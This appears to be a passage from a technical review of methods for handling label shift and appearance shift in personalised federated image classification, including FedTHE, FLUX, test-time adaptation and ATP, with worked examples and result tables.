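Estimates may still be usable when the appearance of images changes only mildly. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of EM that discourages overconfidence during training. One test slightly blurred images and changed their brightness by up to 10%, applying each change with a probability of 30%. A harsher test raised these figures to 20% and 50%. The method had a lower error than ordinary EM in these tests, but the changes were much milder than the severity-5 corruptions that Jiang and Lin used. Wu and colleagues say more research is needed on how well such tests match real data.

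### Fed-ADE's risk estimate and the data behind it

Park and colleagues use the estimated class mix to continue training each client's model after deployment. In their method, Fed-ADE, a client with parameters w minimises

F(w) = Σⱼ q̂(j) · Lⱼ(w),

where q̂ = C⁻¹r is the black-box estimate and Lⱼ(w) is the average loss on labelled examples of class j from before deployment. If the loss is 0.2 on cats and 0.6 on dogs, F is 0.40 for an even mix and 0.52 when 20% of the photos show cats. As dogs become more common, training puts more weight on classifying them correctly.

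The new photos affect training only through q̂ and the learning rate, so the model learns nothing from F about how they look. This is fine if only the class mix has changed, because the old losses per class still apply. But Park and colleagues use the same F in their tests on corrupted images, where the old losses no longer apply and q̂ may also be biased.

In Fed-ADE, the server computes the matrix C from the labelled data it used to train the initial model, then sends it to the clients. It can do this before deployment because C depends only on the original distribution, as *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) notes. But C describes the errors of one particular model, so *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* uses it with the initial model's predictions, even as new data arrive. A client that used its updated model's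 predictions with the old matrix would get a biased estimate.

A company that trained the first version of a photo app on its own labelled collection could supply C, and so could a group of hospitals with a shared reference set, provided the labelled data resemble the clients' data. Many federations exist because nobody has such a collection, so these federations would have to estimate C by pooling counts from clients.

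The losses Lⱼ are harder to supply. They change whenever w changes, so each client must keep labelled examples of every class while it trains. Park and colleagues assume that each client's initial data follow the same distribution as the server's, which is a strong assumption in personalised federated learning because clients typically differ from the start. A phone with no hedgehog photos cannot compute the hedgehog loss, even with an exact figure for how common hedgehogs have become. The server could send some labelled photos to every phone if it is allowed to share them.

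Fed-ADE's theoretical bound on the extra loss from a changing distribution also depends on the confusion matrix C. The bound includes a term proportional to the number of classes divided by σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C. If the model never predicts one of the classes, σ is zero, so the bound is infinite and provides no guarantee.

### Importance weighting across a federation

Clients can also use class frequencies to train a better shared model. In *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution*, each client multiplies the loss on an image by the image's class frequency in a target distribution, divided by that class's frequency in the client's own data. This assumes that the target class frequencies are known and that the images within each class have the same distribution everywhere.

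Wu and colleagues estimate the ratios instead. Each client trains a model on its own data, uses it to estimate how its class mix has changed, and shares only the result. The clients then train a global model together, and client k weights an image of class y by

Σⱼ qⱼ(y) / pₖ(y),

where qⱼ is the new class mix at client j and pₖ is the training mix at client k. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The two experiments with more clients were single runs.

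| Data and number of clients | FedAvg | Estimated ratios | True ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 5 | 54.7 | 75.2 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 45.2 | 56.4 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 39.2 | 53.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 59.4 | 62.2 | – |

On CIFAR-10 with five clients, the estimated ratios gave almost as much benefit as the true ratios. On Fashion-MNIST, SCAFFOLD was the best of the other methods, reaching 57.7%. The gains are large, but they come from a single global model fitted to all clients' new data together. A client whose new class mix differs from the overall mix would still need its own correction.

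The missing-class problem also affects this method, because each client estimates its ratios with a model trained only on its own data. Wu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the share of the rarest class, so it gives no guarantee when a class is missing. Very rare classes cause a milder problem. If only one of a client's 500 training photos shows a hedgehog and hedgehogs make up 10% of the new photos, that photo needs a relative weight of 50, which makes training depend heavily on it.

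*Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning* (2024) weights whole clients instead of single images. The server chooses weights that bring the clients' combined class mix close to a target mix, while keeping them even enough to limit random variation. A client can therefore lack hedgehogs if others have them. But the server must know the target mix, and it can match that mix exactly only if some weighted average of the clients' mixes equals it. For example, if no client has more than 20% hedgehogs, no weights can produce 50%.

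### Prediction sets under label shift

When a photo is unclear, the app could suggest several albums instead of one. Conformal prediction chooses these albums so that the right one is among them with a chosen probability, say 90%. The phone scores each labelled calibration photo by how poorly its correct album fits the model's output. It then finds the threshold below which 90% of these scores fall, and for a new photo it suggests every album whose score is below that threshold.

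The 90% coverage holds only if the new photos resemble the calibration photos. Suppose 90% of the calibration photos show cats and the rest show dogs, and the threshold covers 95% of cats and 45% of dogs, for an overall coverage of 90%. If cats and dogs become equally common, coverage drops to 70%. Weighting each calibration photo by q(y)/p(y) before finding the threshold restores 90% coverage but usually makes the lists longer.

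*Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (Plassier, Makni and colleagues, 2023) applies this weighting across clients. A client with few calibration photos also uses scores from the others, weighted to match its own class mix. Computing the weights requires each client's class counts, so clients send these counts with random noise added.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, each of ten clients had one class that made up 55% of its data, and the client under test had only 50 calibration images. The weighted method gave much better coverage than using that client's scores alone or using all clients' scores without weights. In an ImageNet test, ten clients held mostly easy classes and an eleventh held mostly hard ones. Only the weighted method reached the intended coverage for the eleventh.

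Plassier and colleagues calculate the weights from training labels, so the method handles differences between clients but not changes at one client after training. To follow such changes, a phone could use a class mix estimated from its new photos. Their analysis shows that, if appearance is unchanged, an error in this estimate changes coverage by at most half the sum of the absolute errors in the class shares. With two classes, an estimate that is 7 points off, a typical error for 100 new photos in the cat and dog example, could therefore lower coverage from 90% to about 83% at worst.

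## Mixing or choosing between global and personalised classifiers

A phone can keep the global classifier alongside its personalised one and decide how much to rely on each, so it doesn't have to estimate the new class frequencies. If it always chose the better classifier, it would have the personalised model's accuracy on its owner's usual photos and the global model's accuracy after a label shift, but it has to choose without labels.

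### Two heads on one extractor

Jiang and Lin designed FedTHE (federated test-time head ensemble) to make this choice. Each phone has one feature extractor and two heads. In every training round, the phone trains the extractor and the global head on its own photos, using the balanced softmax, and sends both to the server. It also trains a personal head, which stays on the phone, using a frozen copy of the extractor it received from the server.

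For a new photo, the phone mixes the two heads' logits:

z = e · z_global + (1 − e) · z_personal,

where the weight e lies between 0 and 1. FedRoD also adds the logits of two heads, but in fixed proportions. FedTHE chooses a new e for every photo.

If both heads are calibrated, e controls how strongly the owner's class mix affects the prediction. The balanced head's score for class j is log p(x|j), apart from a constant, while the personal head's score is log p(x|j) + log p(j). Their mixture is

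log p(x|j) + (1 − e) · log p(j).

On a phone whose photos are 90% cats and 10% dogs, the prior odds of cat to dog are nine to one at e = 0, three to one at e = 0.5, and even at e = 1. No value of e favours dogs, so FedTHE can weaken the influence of an outdated class mix but cannot replace it with a new uneven one, something a separate correction for each class could do.

One of Jiang and Lin's experiments suggests that the class mix accounts for most of the difference between a global and a personal classifier. At α = 0.1, models personalised with the ordinary loss scored 87.4% on their clients' own data and 33.1% on other clients' data. When the personalisation step also used the balanced softmax, the scores were 68.5% and 62.7%, both close to the global model's 64.3%.

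### Fitting the weight to one photo

For each photo, FedTHE starts at e = 0.5 and adjusts e in 20 small steps to reduce a two-part loss that needs no label. The network's weights stay fixed.

The first part is the entropy of the mixed prediction, −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j), which is low when the model gives one class nearly all the probability. Minimising it favours the most confident mixture, which is a problem if the personal head is confidently wrong. Suppose that, for a photo of a hedgehog, the personal head scores "cat" 6 points above "hedgehog" while the global head scores "hedgehog" 2 points above "cat". At e = 0.5, "cat" leads by 2 points and has a probability of 88%. Lowering e to 0 raises this to 99.8%, so the entropy loss moves e towards the personal head. The mixture predicts "hedgehog" only when e is above 0.75.

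The second part, the alignment loss, compares the photo's features with two averages from training. The local average h_l is the mean feature vector of the phone's own training photos. Clients send these averages to the server along with their model updates, and the server combines them into a global average h_g. The loss is

e · ‖h′ − h_g‖ + (1 − e) · ‖h′ − h_l‖,

where h′ is a smoothed version of the new photo's feature vector. If h′ is closer to the global average, a larger e reduces the loss, and if it is closer to the local average, a smaller e does. Because the loss is a straight line in e, its minimum is always at 0 or 1. On its own, it therefore pushes the phone to choose one head instead of mixing them.

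The smoothing reduces the noise in a single feature vector. The phone keeps a running history average of its recent photos and sets h′ to 10% of the new photo's features plus 90% of the history. After each photo, it updates the history in the same proportions, 10% new and 90% old. (Parts of the paper's appendix give 30% instead of 10% for the new photo's share of h′.)

FedTHE weights the two losses by how similar the heads' predictions are. If s is the cosine similarity of their probability vectors, the total loss is

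s · (entropy loss) + (1 − s) · (alignment loss).

Suppose the personal head gives a photo 90% cat and 10% dog, and the global head gives it 10% cat, 10% dog and 80% hedgehog. Then s is about 0.14, so the alignment loss has 86% of the weight. If the global head had instead given 80% cat and 20% dog, s would be 0.99 and the entropy loss would have 99% of the weight. Relying on the entropy loss is fairly safe in that case because both heads favour cat.

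After choosing e, FedTHE+ adds a second stage that briefly adapts the whole network to the photo with MEMO, which lowers the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of the photo. This order follows the idea that training the head first and the whole network afterwards distorts the features less.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy in per cent at α = 0.1, with the small network and 20 clients.

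| Model | Own data | Corrupted | Naturally shifted | Out-of-client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (global model) | 64.3 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 64.3 |
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 87.8 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| FedTHE | 89.6 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 57.1 |
| FedTHE+ | 90.6 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 58.3 |

FedTHE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that fine-tuning had lost on other clients' data, without losing accuracy on the client's own data. The extra stage in FedTHE+ added about one point on each test.

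The advantage shrinks as clients become more alike. At α = 1, FedTHE scored 68.4% on other clients' data, compared with 60.0% for fine-tuning and 73.1% for FedAvg. At α = 10, FedTHE was within about two percentage points of FedAvg on every test.

FedTHE also improved accuracy when images were both corrupted and from other clients, from 26.8% to 44.7% for the small network at α = 0.1 and from 46.7% to 66.0% for ResNet-20 at α = 1. FedTHE+ scored only 45.2% in the ResNet-20 test. This may be a misprint, because FedTHE+'s extra stage made little difference in the other tests of the combined shift.

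With a small transformer at α = 1, FedTHE raised out-of-client accuracy from 62.6% to 76.7%. Most of this gain came from mixing the two heads almost equally, because FedTHE could hardly adjust the mixing weight e. Jiang and Lin used a tenth of the usual step size for this network, so 20 steps keep e between about 0.4 and 0.6, whereas with the usual step size it can reach about 0.98.

On ImageNet at α = 0.1, FedTHE scored 93.0% on clients' own data, against 77.8% for fine-tuning. That test has no shift, so the 15-point gain must come from how FedTHE trains and combines its heads. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos selected for being hard to classify, FedTHE scored 13.7%, below fine-tuning's 16.5%.

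The out-of-client gain may also depend on the amount of training data. With half as many training images at α = 0.1, FedTHE scored 26.0% on other clients' data, only about one point more than fine-tuned models with MEMO. But these experiments are hard to interpret, because the models with MEMO scored 28.3% with all the images, 49.4% with three quarters and 25.1% with half. Something besides the number of images, perhaps the clients' class mixes, probably changed between runs.

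### What each loss contributes

Jiang and Lin also removed parts of FedTHE one at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent at α = 0.1. The first row is the two-head model without either loss.

| How the phone chooses e | Own data | Corrupted | Naturally shifted | Out-of-client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 88.7 | 81.1 | 80.2 | 32.9 |
| Entropy loss alone | 71.4 | 60.5 | 57.4 | 49.6 |
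| Alignment loss alone | 87.4 | 76.1 | 77.0 | 63.4 |
| Both losses, equal weights | 88.5 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 41.5 |
| Both, weighted by similarity (FedTHE) | 89.6 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 57.1 |

With the alignment loss alone, out-of-client accuracy nearly doubled and came within a point of the global model's. Both heads use the same feature vectors, so these must still contain the information needed to recognise classes missing from the client's data, even though the personal head doesn't use it. FedTHE never personalises the extractor, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning the whole network would have damaged the features.

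Alignment alone also lowered accuracy by 5 points on corrupted images, where the class mix hadn't changed and the personal head was still the better choice. Corruption moves feature vectors, presumably bringing some closer to the global average. The global model is about 29 points less accurate than the personal head on these images, so wrongly switching about one in six to it would explain the whole loss. Distance from the two averages shows that something has changed, but not whether it was the class mix or how the images look.

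Confidence is a poor guide to which head to use. With the entropy loss alone, the model fell from 88.7% to 71.4% on the client's own data, and the damage from label shift was only partly repaired. The fall suggests that the model often favoured the global head when the personal head was right. In the hedgehog example, it wrongly favoured the personal head.

Weighting by similarity limits both problems because it relies on confidence mainly when the two heads agree, and a wrong e matters less then. The balanced softmax in global training matters much less, since removing it lowered FedTHE's accuracy by less than one point on every test.

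### Whether the order of the photos matters

The order of test samples greatly affects FedTHE's performance, as shown by comparing its score on the benchmark's mixed test with its scores on the other four tests. The mixed test shuffles the images from those four together. Jiang and Lin cite it when they describe their methods as robust to the order of test samples, and FedTHE scores higher on it than the earlier methods they tested.

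Fine-tuned models treat every image independently, so their score on the mixed test equals their average over the four separate tests. FedTHE averages 77.3% on the separate tests but scores 72.1% when the images are shuffled. All figures in the table are for α = 0.1.

| Version | Average of the four separate tests | Shuffled together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0.0 |
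| Entropy loss alone | 59.7 | 60.0 | +0.3 |
| FedTHE without the history average | 73.1 | 71.9 | −1.2 |
| Both losses, equal weights | 73.0 | 70.6 | −2.4 |
| FedTHE | 77.3 | 72.1 | −5.2 |
| FedTHE+ | 78.4 | 72.9 | −5.5 |
| Alignment loss alone | 76.0 | 68.0 | −8.0 |

The history average causes most of this gap. Removing it shrinks the gap from 5.2 points to 1.2. The gap is largest with only the alignment loss, which uses the history, and disappears with only the entropy loss. FedTHE without the history should have no gap either, so the remaining 1.2 points may be variation between runs.

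Suppose, as a simplified example, that each photo's feature is a single number, with a local average of 0 and a global average of 1. In the out-of-client test, every photo comes from another client, so the history is close to 1. A typical photo with a feature of 1 then has a smoothed value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, and the alignment loss favours the global head. In the mixed test, only a quarter of recent photos come from other clients, so the history is close to 0.25. The same photo now has a smoothed value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, which is closer to the local average, so the loss favours the personal head. Raising the new photo's weight from 10% to 30% would increase the smoothed value to 0.475, which is still closer to the local average.

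In the separate tests, the history therefore indicates which test the photos come from. If the whole difference came from other clients' images, FedTHE's accuracy on them would fall from 57% to about 36% in the mixed test, not far above fine-tuning's 33%. Jiang and Lin don't report this figure separately. They found that putting more weight on recent photos improved the mixed score, while a history that changes more slowly generally worked better in the separate tests.

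Relying on recent photos can be useful when a change lasts. If an owner moves abroad and photographs only the new country's animals, recent photos are good evidence about the next one. In the example above, the smoothed value comes closer to the global average after about six new photos. But if the owner photographs one hedgehog among dozens of cats, the earlier cat photos make the method less likely to use the head that could recognise the hedgehog.

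On shuffled images, choosing e for each photo also had little advantage over a good fixed value. Jiang and Lin worked out the accuracy the two-head model would have if each client used the single value of e that worked best on its mixed test. Finding that value would require labels. FedTHE came very close to that accuracy, and FedTHE+ exceeded it at α = 0.1 and α = 1.

The gap doesn't occur in every setting. At α = 1 it was only 0.6 points for the small network and 1.4 for ResNet-20, and at α = 10 FedTHE scored 0.9 points higher on the shuffled images. These smaller gaps make sense because the two heads differ less when clients are more alike. The gap of only 0.7 points with 100 clients at α = 0.1 is harder to explain.

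For the same reason, the break-even calculation used for fine-tuned models doesn't apply to FedTHE. FedTHE's accuracy on photos from other clients' class mixes depends on how many there are and whether they arrive together. A calculation from the separate scores ignores this, so we can't rely on its result, which is that FedTHE beats the global model unless more than 78% of new photos come from those mixes.

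### Weighting classifiers by their uncertainty

TPFL, the method by Chen and Zhu that lets a model abstain, combines classifiers without using a history. To combine two models A and B, it averages the evidence E that they output for each class, giving less weight to a model with a higher uncertainty u:

E = [(1 − u_A) · E_A + (1 − u_B) · E_B] / (2 − u_A − u_B).

With ten classes, a global model with 40 units of evidence for "hedgehog" has an uncertainty of 10/50 = 20%, and a personalised model with 2 units for "cat" has an uncertainty of 10/12 = 83%. Their combination has 33 units for "hedgehog" and 0.3 for "cat". But if the personalised model had 90 units for "cat", the combination would have 48 for "cat" and 19 for "hedgehog". The method therefore recognises a hedgehog only if the personalised model produces little evidence for the wrong animals.

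Chen and Zhu chose this design after testing simpler ways of combining global and personalised models. Adding the two models' logits, as in FedRoD, lowered some clients' accuracy, mainly on their most common classes. Chen and Zhu attribute this to noise from the global model on classes that the personalised model already handles well.

TPFL combines the personalised model with two copies of the global model. Before deployment, each phone retrains the heads of these copies on balanced versions of its own data. For one copy it repeats photos of rare animals, and for the other it leaves out some photos of common animals. Neither way of balancing the data can add hedgehog photos to a phone that has none. Retraining may even make the copies worse at recognising hedgehogs, since TPFL's loss penalises evidence for every class except the correct one.

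TPFL makes each prediction from a single unlabelled photo, using roughly twice the computation of an ordinary prediction. With ten clients and α = 0.1, its accuracy on clients' own CIFAR-10 data was 90.1%, against 89.5% for FedRep, the best of the other methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, its accuracy was 29.3%, below Ditto's 32.9%. Chen and Zhu don't test the personalised models on other clients' data, so they haven't shown that weighting by uncertainty helps after a label shift.

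### Correcting one balanced model

In *A Joint Training-Calibration Framework for Test-Time Personalization with Label Distribution Shift*, Xu and Huang (2023) use a single global model with no personal head. They train it to be balanced across classes, estimate the class mix of the data it receives after deployment, and adjust its predictions to match. They report better results than earlier methods under several kinds of label shift, and stress that the global model must be balanced before its predictions are adjusted.

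This has two advantages over mixing heads when only the class mix has changed. The model can favour any class, including dogs on a phone that used to hold mostly cats, and it can still recognise classes that were missing from the phone's training data, as the global model does. But the phone needs enough unlabelled photos to estimate the class mix, whereas FedTHE can start with one. Corrupted photos can also bias the estimate, as they did when Bao and colleagues used a similar correction.

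Models built on CLIP can also balance global and personal components. In *Controllable Federated Prompt Learning at Test Time*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use only unlabelled data from the new setting to adjust the balance among a prompt from federated training, a personal prompt and a neutral CLIP prompt. The neutral prompt could help when neither trained prompt suits the new images.

### Choosing a model trained on similar data

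A phone that has only a global and a personal classifier may have no model that suits its new photos. Some federations therefore train several models, each on a group of similar clients, and a phone whose photos change could switch to another group's model.

Grouping whole clients puts owners with many cats together, which biases their shared model towards cats. *ClassTer* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead groups clients separately for each class, so a phone can share its cat training with some phones and its dog training with others. It then combines the group models through distillation, which trains a model to reproduce other models' predictions. This produces one general model, so the phone doesn't have to choose between models after deployment. ClassTer's largest gains over existing approaches were a 50.45% improvement in accuracy and a 91% reduction in training time.

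*FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the group models separate and lets a new client choose one without labels. During training, each client compresses its feature vectors to about ten numbers each and summarises them by their mean and spread, overall and for each class. The server groups clients with similar summaries, without a preset number of groups, and trains one model per group. A new client computes only the overall summary, which needs no labels, and uses the model of the group whose average summary is closest.

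*Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (February 2026) extends this approach to clients whose data change during training. In each round, a client compares its current summary with all the summaries from the previous round and starts from a weighted average of those clients' models. The weights are proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance between summaries. If three earlier clients are at distances 0.5, 1 and 3, their models get weights of 59%, 36% and 5%, and a threshold can remove the last one. A client whose photos change can therefore start from models trained on similar photos, even if other clients trained them. After training, a client without labels uses the final-round model whose summary is closest to its own.

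The table compares each method with the best of the other federated methods in the same study. Neither study's clients had labels when choosing a model. The scores are averages over many kinds and degrees of change, so they can't be compared between the two studies. FLUX's scores on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, are areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 50. The other scores are accuracies in per cent.

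| Data set | FLUX | Best other method | Profile mapping | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0 | 86.1 | 90.7 | 76.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.2 | 69.4 | 79.9 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 44.2 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.3 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| CheXpert | 78.6 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 72.3 |
| Office-Home | 39.2 | 37.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |

*Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* reports gains of 8 to 14 points for FLUX on the four data sets with simulated changes. On CheXpert and Office-Home, which keep their natural differences, the gains are 0.1 and 0.3 points, smaller than the standard deviations of the scores.

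FLUX can also do worse than a personalised model when nothing has changed. On CIFAR-10, APFL's personalised models scored 44.7% and FLUX scored 38.6% when the test client had taken part in training and could identify its own model. When clients could not identify their own model and had to choose one, APFL fell to 36.6%, while FLUX scored 38.7%. A phone would therefore do better to keep its own personalised model until it has evidence of a change.

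Both methods summarise many photos at once, which causes a problem similar to the one with FedTHE's history. A phone with mostly old kinds of photo and a few new ones gets one average summary and one model for all of them. The methods also cannot detect concept shift, because their summaries use only the inputs.

The available models also limit both methods. The phone can choose a model suited to snowy photos only if some client trained on snow. With profile mapping, that client must also have had snowy photos in the final round, because the method doesn't keep models for kinds of data that appeared only in earlier rounds. If training ends in July, there may be no model for snow. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* suggests saving models for rare kinds of data during training.

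## Adapting network weights at test time, and why the remedy for one shift can worsen the other

If no client ever trained on snowy photos, the phone has no suitable model to switch to. Test-time adaptation instead updates the phone's own network using new, unlabelled photos as they arrive. Researchers designed most of these methods for changes in appearance, and some make the network much worse when the class mix changes.

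### Learning from unlabelled photos

The simplest method, BN-adapt, keeps the trained weights fixed and replaces only the batch normalisation statistics with those of the current batch of photos, as Schneider and colleagues did with corrupted images.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adds a training step that makes the predictions more confident. For each batch, it re-estimates the batch-normalisation statistics, then lowers the average entropy of the predictions by changing only the scale and offset applied to each feature after normalisation. Tent works on a network trained in the ordinary way, and it set a new record on ImageNet-C. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) also tests EATA, a variant that skips photos with unreliable predictions and aims to preserve what the network learned in training.

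Lowering entropy favours the class that is already ahead. If a prediction has entropy H, a small step down the entropy gradient changes the score of class j in proportion to

p(j) · (log p(j) + H),

so the score rises only if p(j) is above exp(−H). Suppose a photo gets 60% for cat, 39% for dog and 1% for hedgehog. The entropy is 0.72 and the threshold is 49%, so only the cat score rises. That helps if the photo shows a blurred cat, but not if it shows a hedgehog.

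MEMO, the second stage of FedTHE+, adapts the network to one photo at a time. It makes altered copies of the photo, averages the network's predictions for them, and takes a single gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of that average (*MEMO*, 2021). The entropy is low only if the predictions are confident and agree with one another.

Test-time training (TTT) requires adding a second head to the network during training, which learns to predict how far an image has been rotated. After deployment, the phone rotates each new photo by a known angle and uses that angle as the label to train the feature extractor. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this approach depends on how relevant the extra task is to the main one, while methods that work on any trained network have less reliable signals to learn from.

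T3A keeps the extractor and replaces the head with one prototype per class. It updates each prototype with the feature vectors of new photos that the model assigns to that class. A new photo goes to the class with the closest prototype.

### What new normalisation statistics repair and what they damage

Suppose a change in appearance turns every value z of a feature into a·z + b, with a above zero. The feature's mean μ becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation σ becomes aσ. Normalising with the new statistics gives

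(a·z + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (z − μ) / σ,

which is what the next layer received before the change. This is Proposition 3.2 of Bao and colleagues, who also assume that the features are independent of one another. In the earlier fog example, a feature's mean fell from 2 to 1 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. A photo whose feature was 3 in clear weather now has 1.5. The old statistics rescale this to −0.5, while the new ones give 1, the same as in clear weather.

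The mean also changes when the class mix does, even if the animals look the same as before. Bao and colleagues illustrate this with a single-feature network and two classes, here called cats and dogs. The feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, centred at 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Training used equal numbers of each, so the recorded mean is 0. The network answers "cat" when the rescaled feature is above zero. Cats then become five sixths of the photos, which raises the mean to 0.67. The accuracies below are calculated from these figures.

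| Mean used for normalisation | Cats recognised | Dogs recognised | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, from training | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.67, from the new photos | 66% | 98% | 71% |
| −0.52, moved the opposite way | 97% | 73% | 93% |

Re-estimating the mean moves the boundary between the classes into the middle of the cat examples. Because there are so many cats, the best boundary lies on the other side of zero, so moving the mean away from its new estimate acts like a correction for the class mix.

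If the class mix stays even but a new camera adds 0.67 to the feature in every photo, the mean is again 0.67. This time the old statistics give 82% accuracy, and the new ones restore it to 89%. The same change in the mean can therefore require either keeping the old statistics or replacing them, depending on its cause.

Experiments with real networks show the same problem. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) re-estimated the statistics from images of a single class, and the network then did very badly on that class. According to *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022), re-estimation also needs large batches with the same class mix as the training data. A phone's batches may not meet this condition even if its owner's habits never change, since 20 photos from one walk may all show the same dog.

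The damage comes mainly from the later layers. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) re-estimated normalisation statistics on CIFAR-10-C, using images from only some of the classes. When the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers kept their old statistics, accuracy stayed high even if all the images came from one class. Keeping the old statistics in the first layers instead did not help. The paper attributes this to early layers responding to edges and colours, which many classes share, while later layers respond to features of particular classes.

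The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) moved networks between three collections of leaf photos with different mixes of diseases. Re-estimating statistics failed throughout, and the harm tended to grow with δ, the distance between the class mixes (a rank correlation of 0.62). ResNet50, which had the most normalisation layers of the three networks tested, was harmed most. The paper attributes this to depth, but the evidence is weak because it tested only three networks, which also differ in other ways.

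### Results on personalised models

Jiang and Lin applied TTT, MEMO and T3A to their fine-tuned models from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They left out Tent because it relies on batch normalisation, which their networks lack, and because MEMO performs better. The accuracies are percentages at α = 0.1.

| Model | Own data | Corrupted | Naturally shifted | Out-of-client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no adaptation | 87.8 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
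| With TTT | 87.7 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 32.2 |
| With MEMO | 88.2 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 28.3 |
| With T3A | 83.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 36.8 |

None of the three methods recovered the accuracy lost to label shift or improved accuracy on corrupted images. By comparison, FedTHE scored 57.1% on other clients' data.

MEMO's effect depends on the model it is applied to. It raised the global model's out-of-client accuracy from 64.3% to 66.9% but lowered that of the fine-tuned models by about 4 points. At α = 1 it again helped the global model (by 1.7 points) and hurt the fine-tuned ones (by 2.2). These differences are not much larger than the variation between random seeds, but their direction fits how entropy minimisation works. For an image of a class the client lacks, a personalised model's top prediction is nearly always wrong, and MEMO makes the model more confident in it.

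TTT made little difference on any test. Predicting rotations may improve the features, but it carries no information about how common each class has become, and the features were probably not the main problem.

T3A scored 4.2 points higher than the unadapted personalised model on other clients' data and 4.0 points lower on the client's own. Replacing the trained head with prototypes probably weakens the model's preference for common classes, which is useful only until the labels shift. If a client's new images come partly from its old class mix and partly from other clients' mixes, T3A beats the personalised model only when more than 49% come from the others, but the unadapted global model already beats T3A above 41%. One of the two unadapted models is therefore better than T3A whatever the share.

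The gains were also small on ImageNet at α = 1, where MEMO added 2.6 points on ordinary photos and at most 1.1 on the three shifted test sets.

### ATP: learning how far to adapt each part

Bao and colleagues argue that these methods fail because their designers decide in advance which parts of the network to change. ATP (adaptive test-time personalisation) uses clients that have labels to learn which parts to change. It divides the network into modules, treating the mean, variance, scale and offset of each batch normalisation layer as separate modules. Each module l has an adaptation rate rₗ, which starts at zero.

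1. The server trains a global model with FedAvg and sends it to the source clients, which keep its weights fixed as a starting point.
2. A source client takes a batch of its images and sets their labels aside. For each module it computes a direction hₗ. For a recorded mean or variance, this is the batch's value minus the stored value. For trained weights, it is the direction that lowers the entropy of the predictions.
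3. It adapts every module by setting wₗ ← wₗ + rₗ · hₗ.
4. It then uses the labels to measure the adapted model's loss and adjusts the rates to lower that loss. A rate rises if hₗ points in a direction that the labels also favour. If the labels favour the opposite direction, the rate falls and can become negative.
5. The server averages the clients' rates and starts the next round.
6. After training, a new client without labels downloads the global model and the rates, and carries out steps 2 and 3 on its own images.

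Clients and the server exchange only the rates during this training, so it requires little communication. In ATP-batch, a new client adapts to each batch separately. ATP-online averages the update directions from all batches so far and always starts from the global model. Other online methods keep updating the same network, and after many updates they may lower the entropy while making more errors.

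To test ATP, Bao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 240 source clients and 60 new clients. For label shift, each client had 80 images from each of two classes and five from each of the other eight. For feature shift, the source clients' images had 15 kinds of corruption and the new clients' images had four other kinds. The network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, processed 20 images at a time. The table gives percentage accuracy on the new clients.

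| Method | Feature shift | Label shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.4 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
| BN-adapt | 73.5 | 54.5 | 50.4 |
| Tent | 71.8 | 50.1 | 46.1 |
| T3A | 69.5 | 71.7 | 62.2 |
| MEMO | 72.4 | 77.3 | 68.1 |
| Class-mix correction (EM) | 65.2 | 80.7 | 69.9 |
| ATP-batch | 73.7 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| ATP-online | 74.1 | 82.0 | 75.4 |

BN-adapt gained 4 points under feature shift but lost 18 under label shift, while the class-mix correction helped under label shift and hurt under feature shift. Most of Tent's loss under label shift came from the new batch-norm statistics, since BN-adapt alone lost nearly as much. MEMO helped in all three tests, as it did with Jiang and Lin's global model, but it takes a lot of computation because it processes many copies of each image.

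ATP's learned rates match the one-feature example. Under feature shift, the rates for the means and variances were positive, so the statistics moved towards those of the new images. Under label shift, these rates were negative, and ATP also adapted the last layer, where an offset can correct for the class mix.

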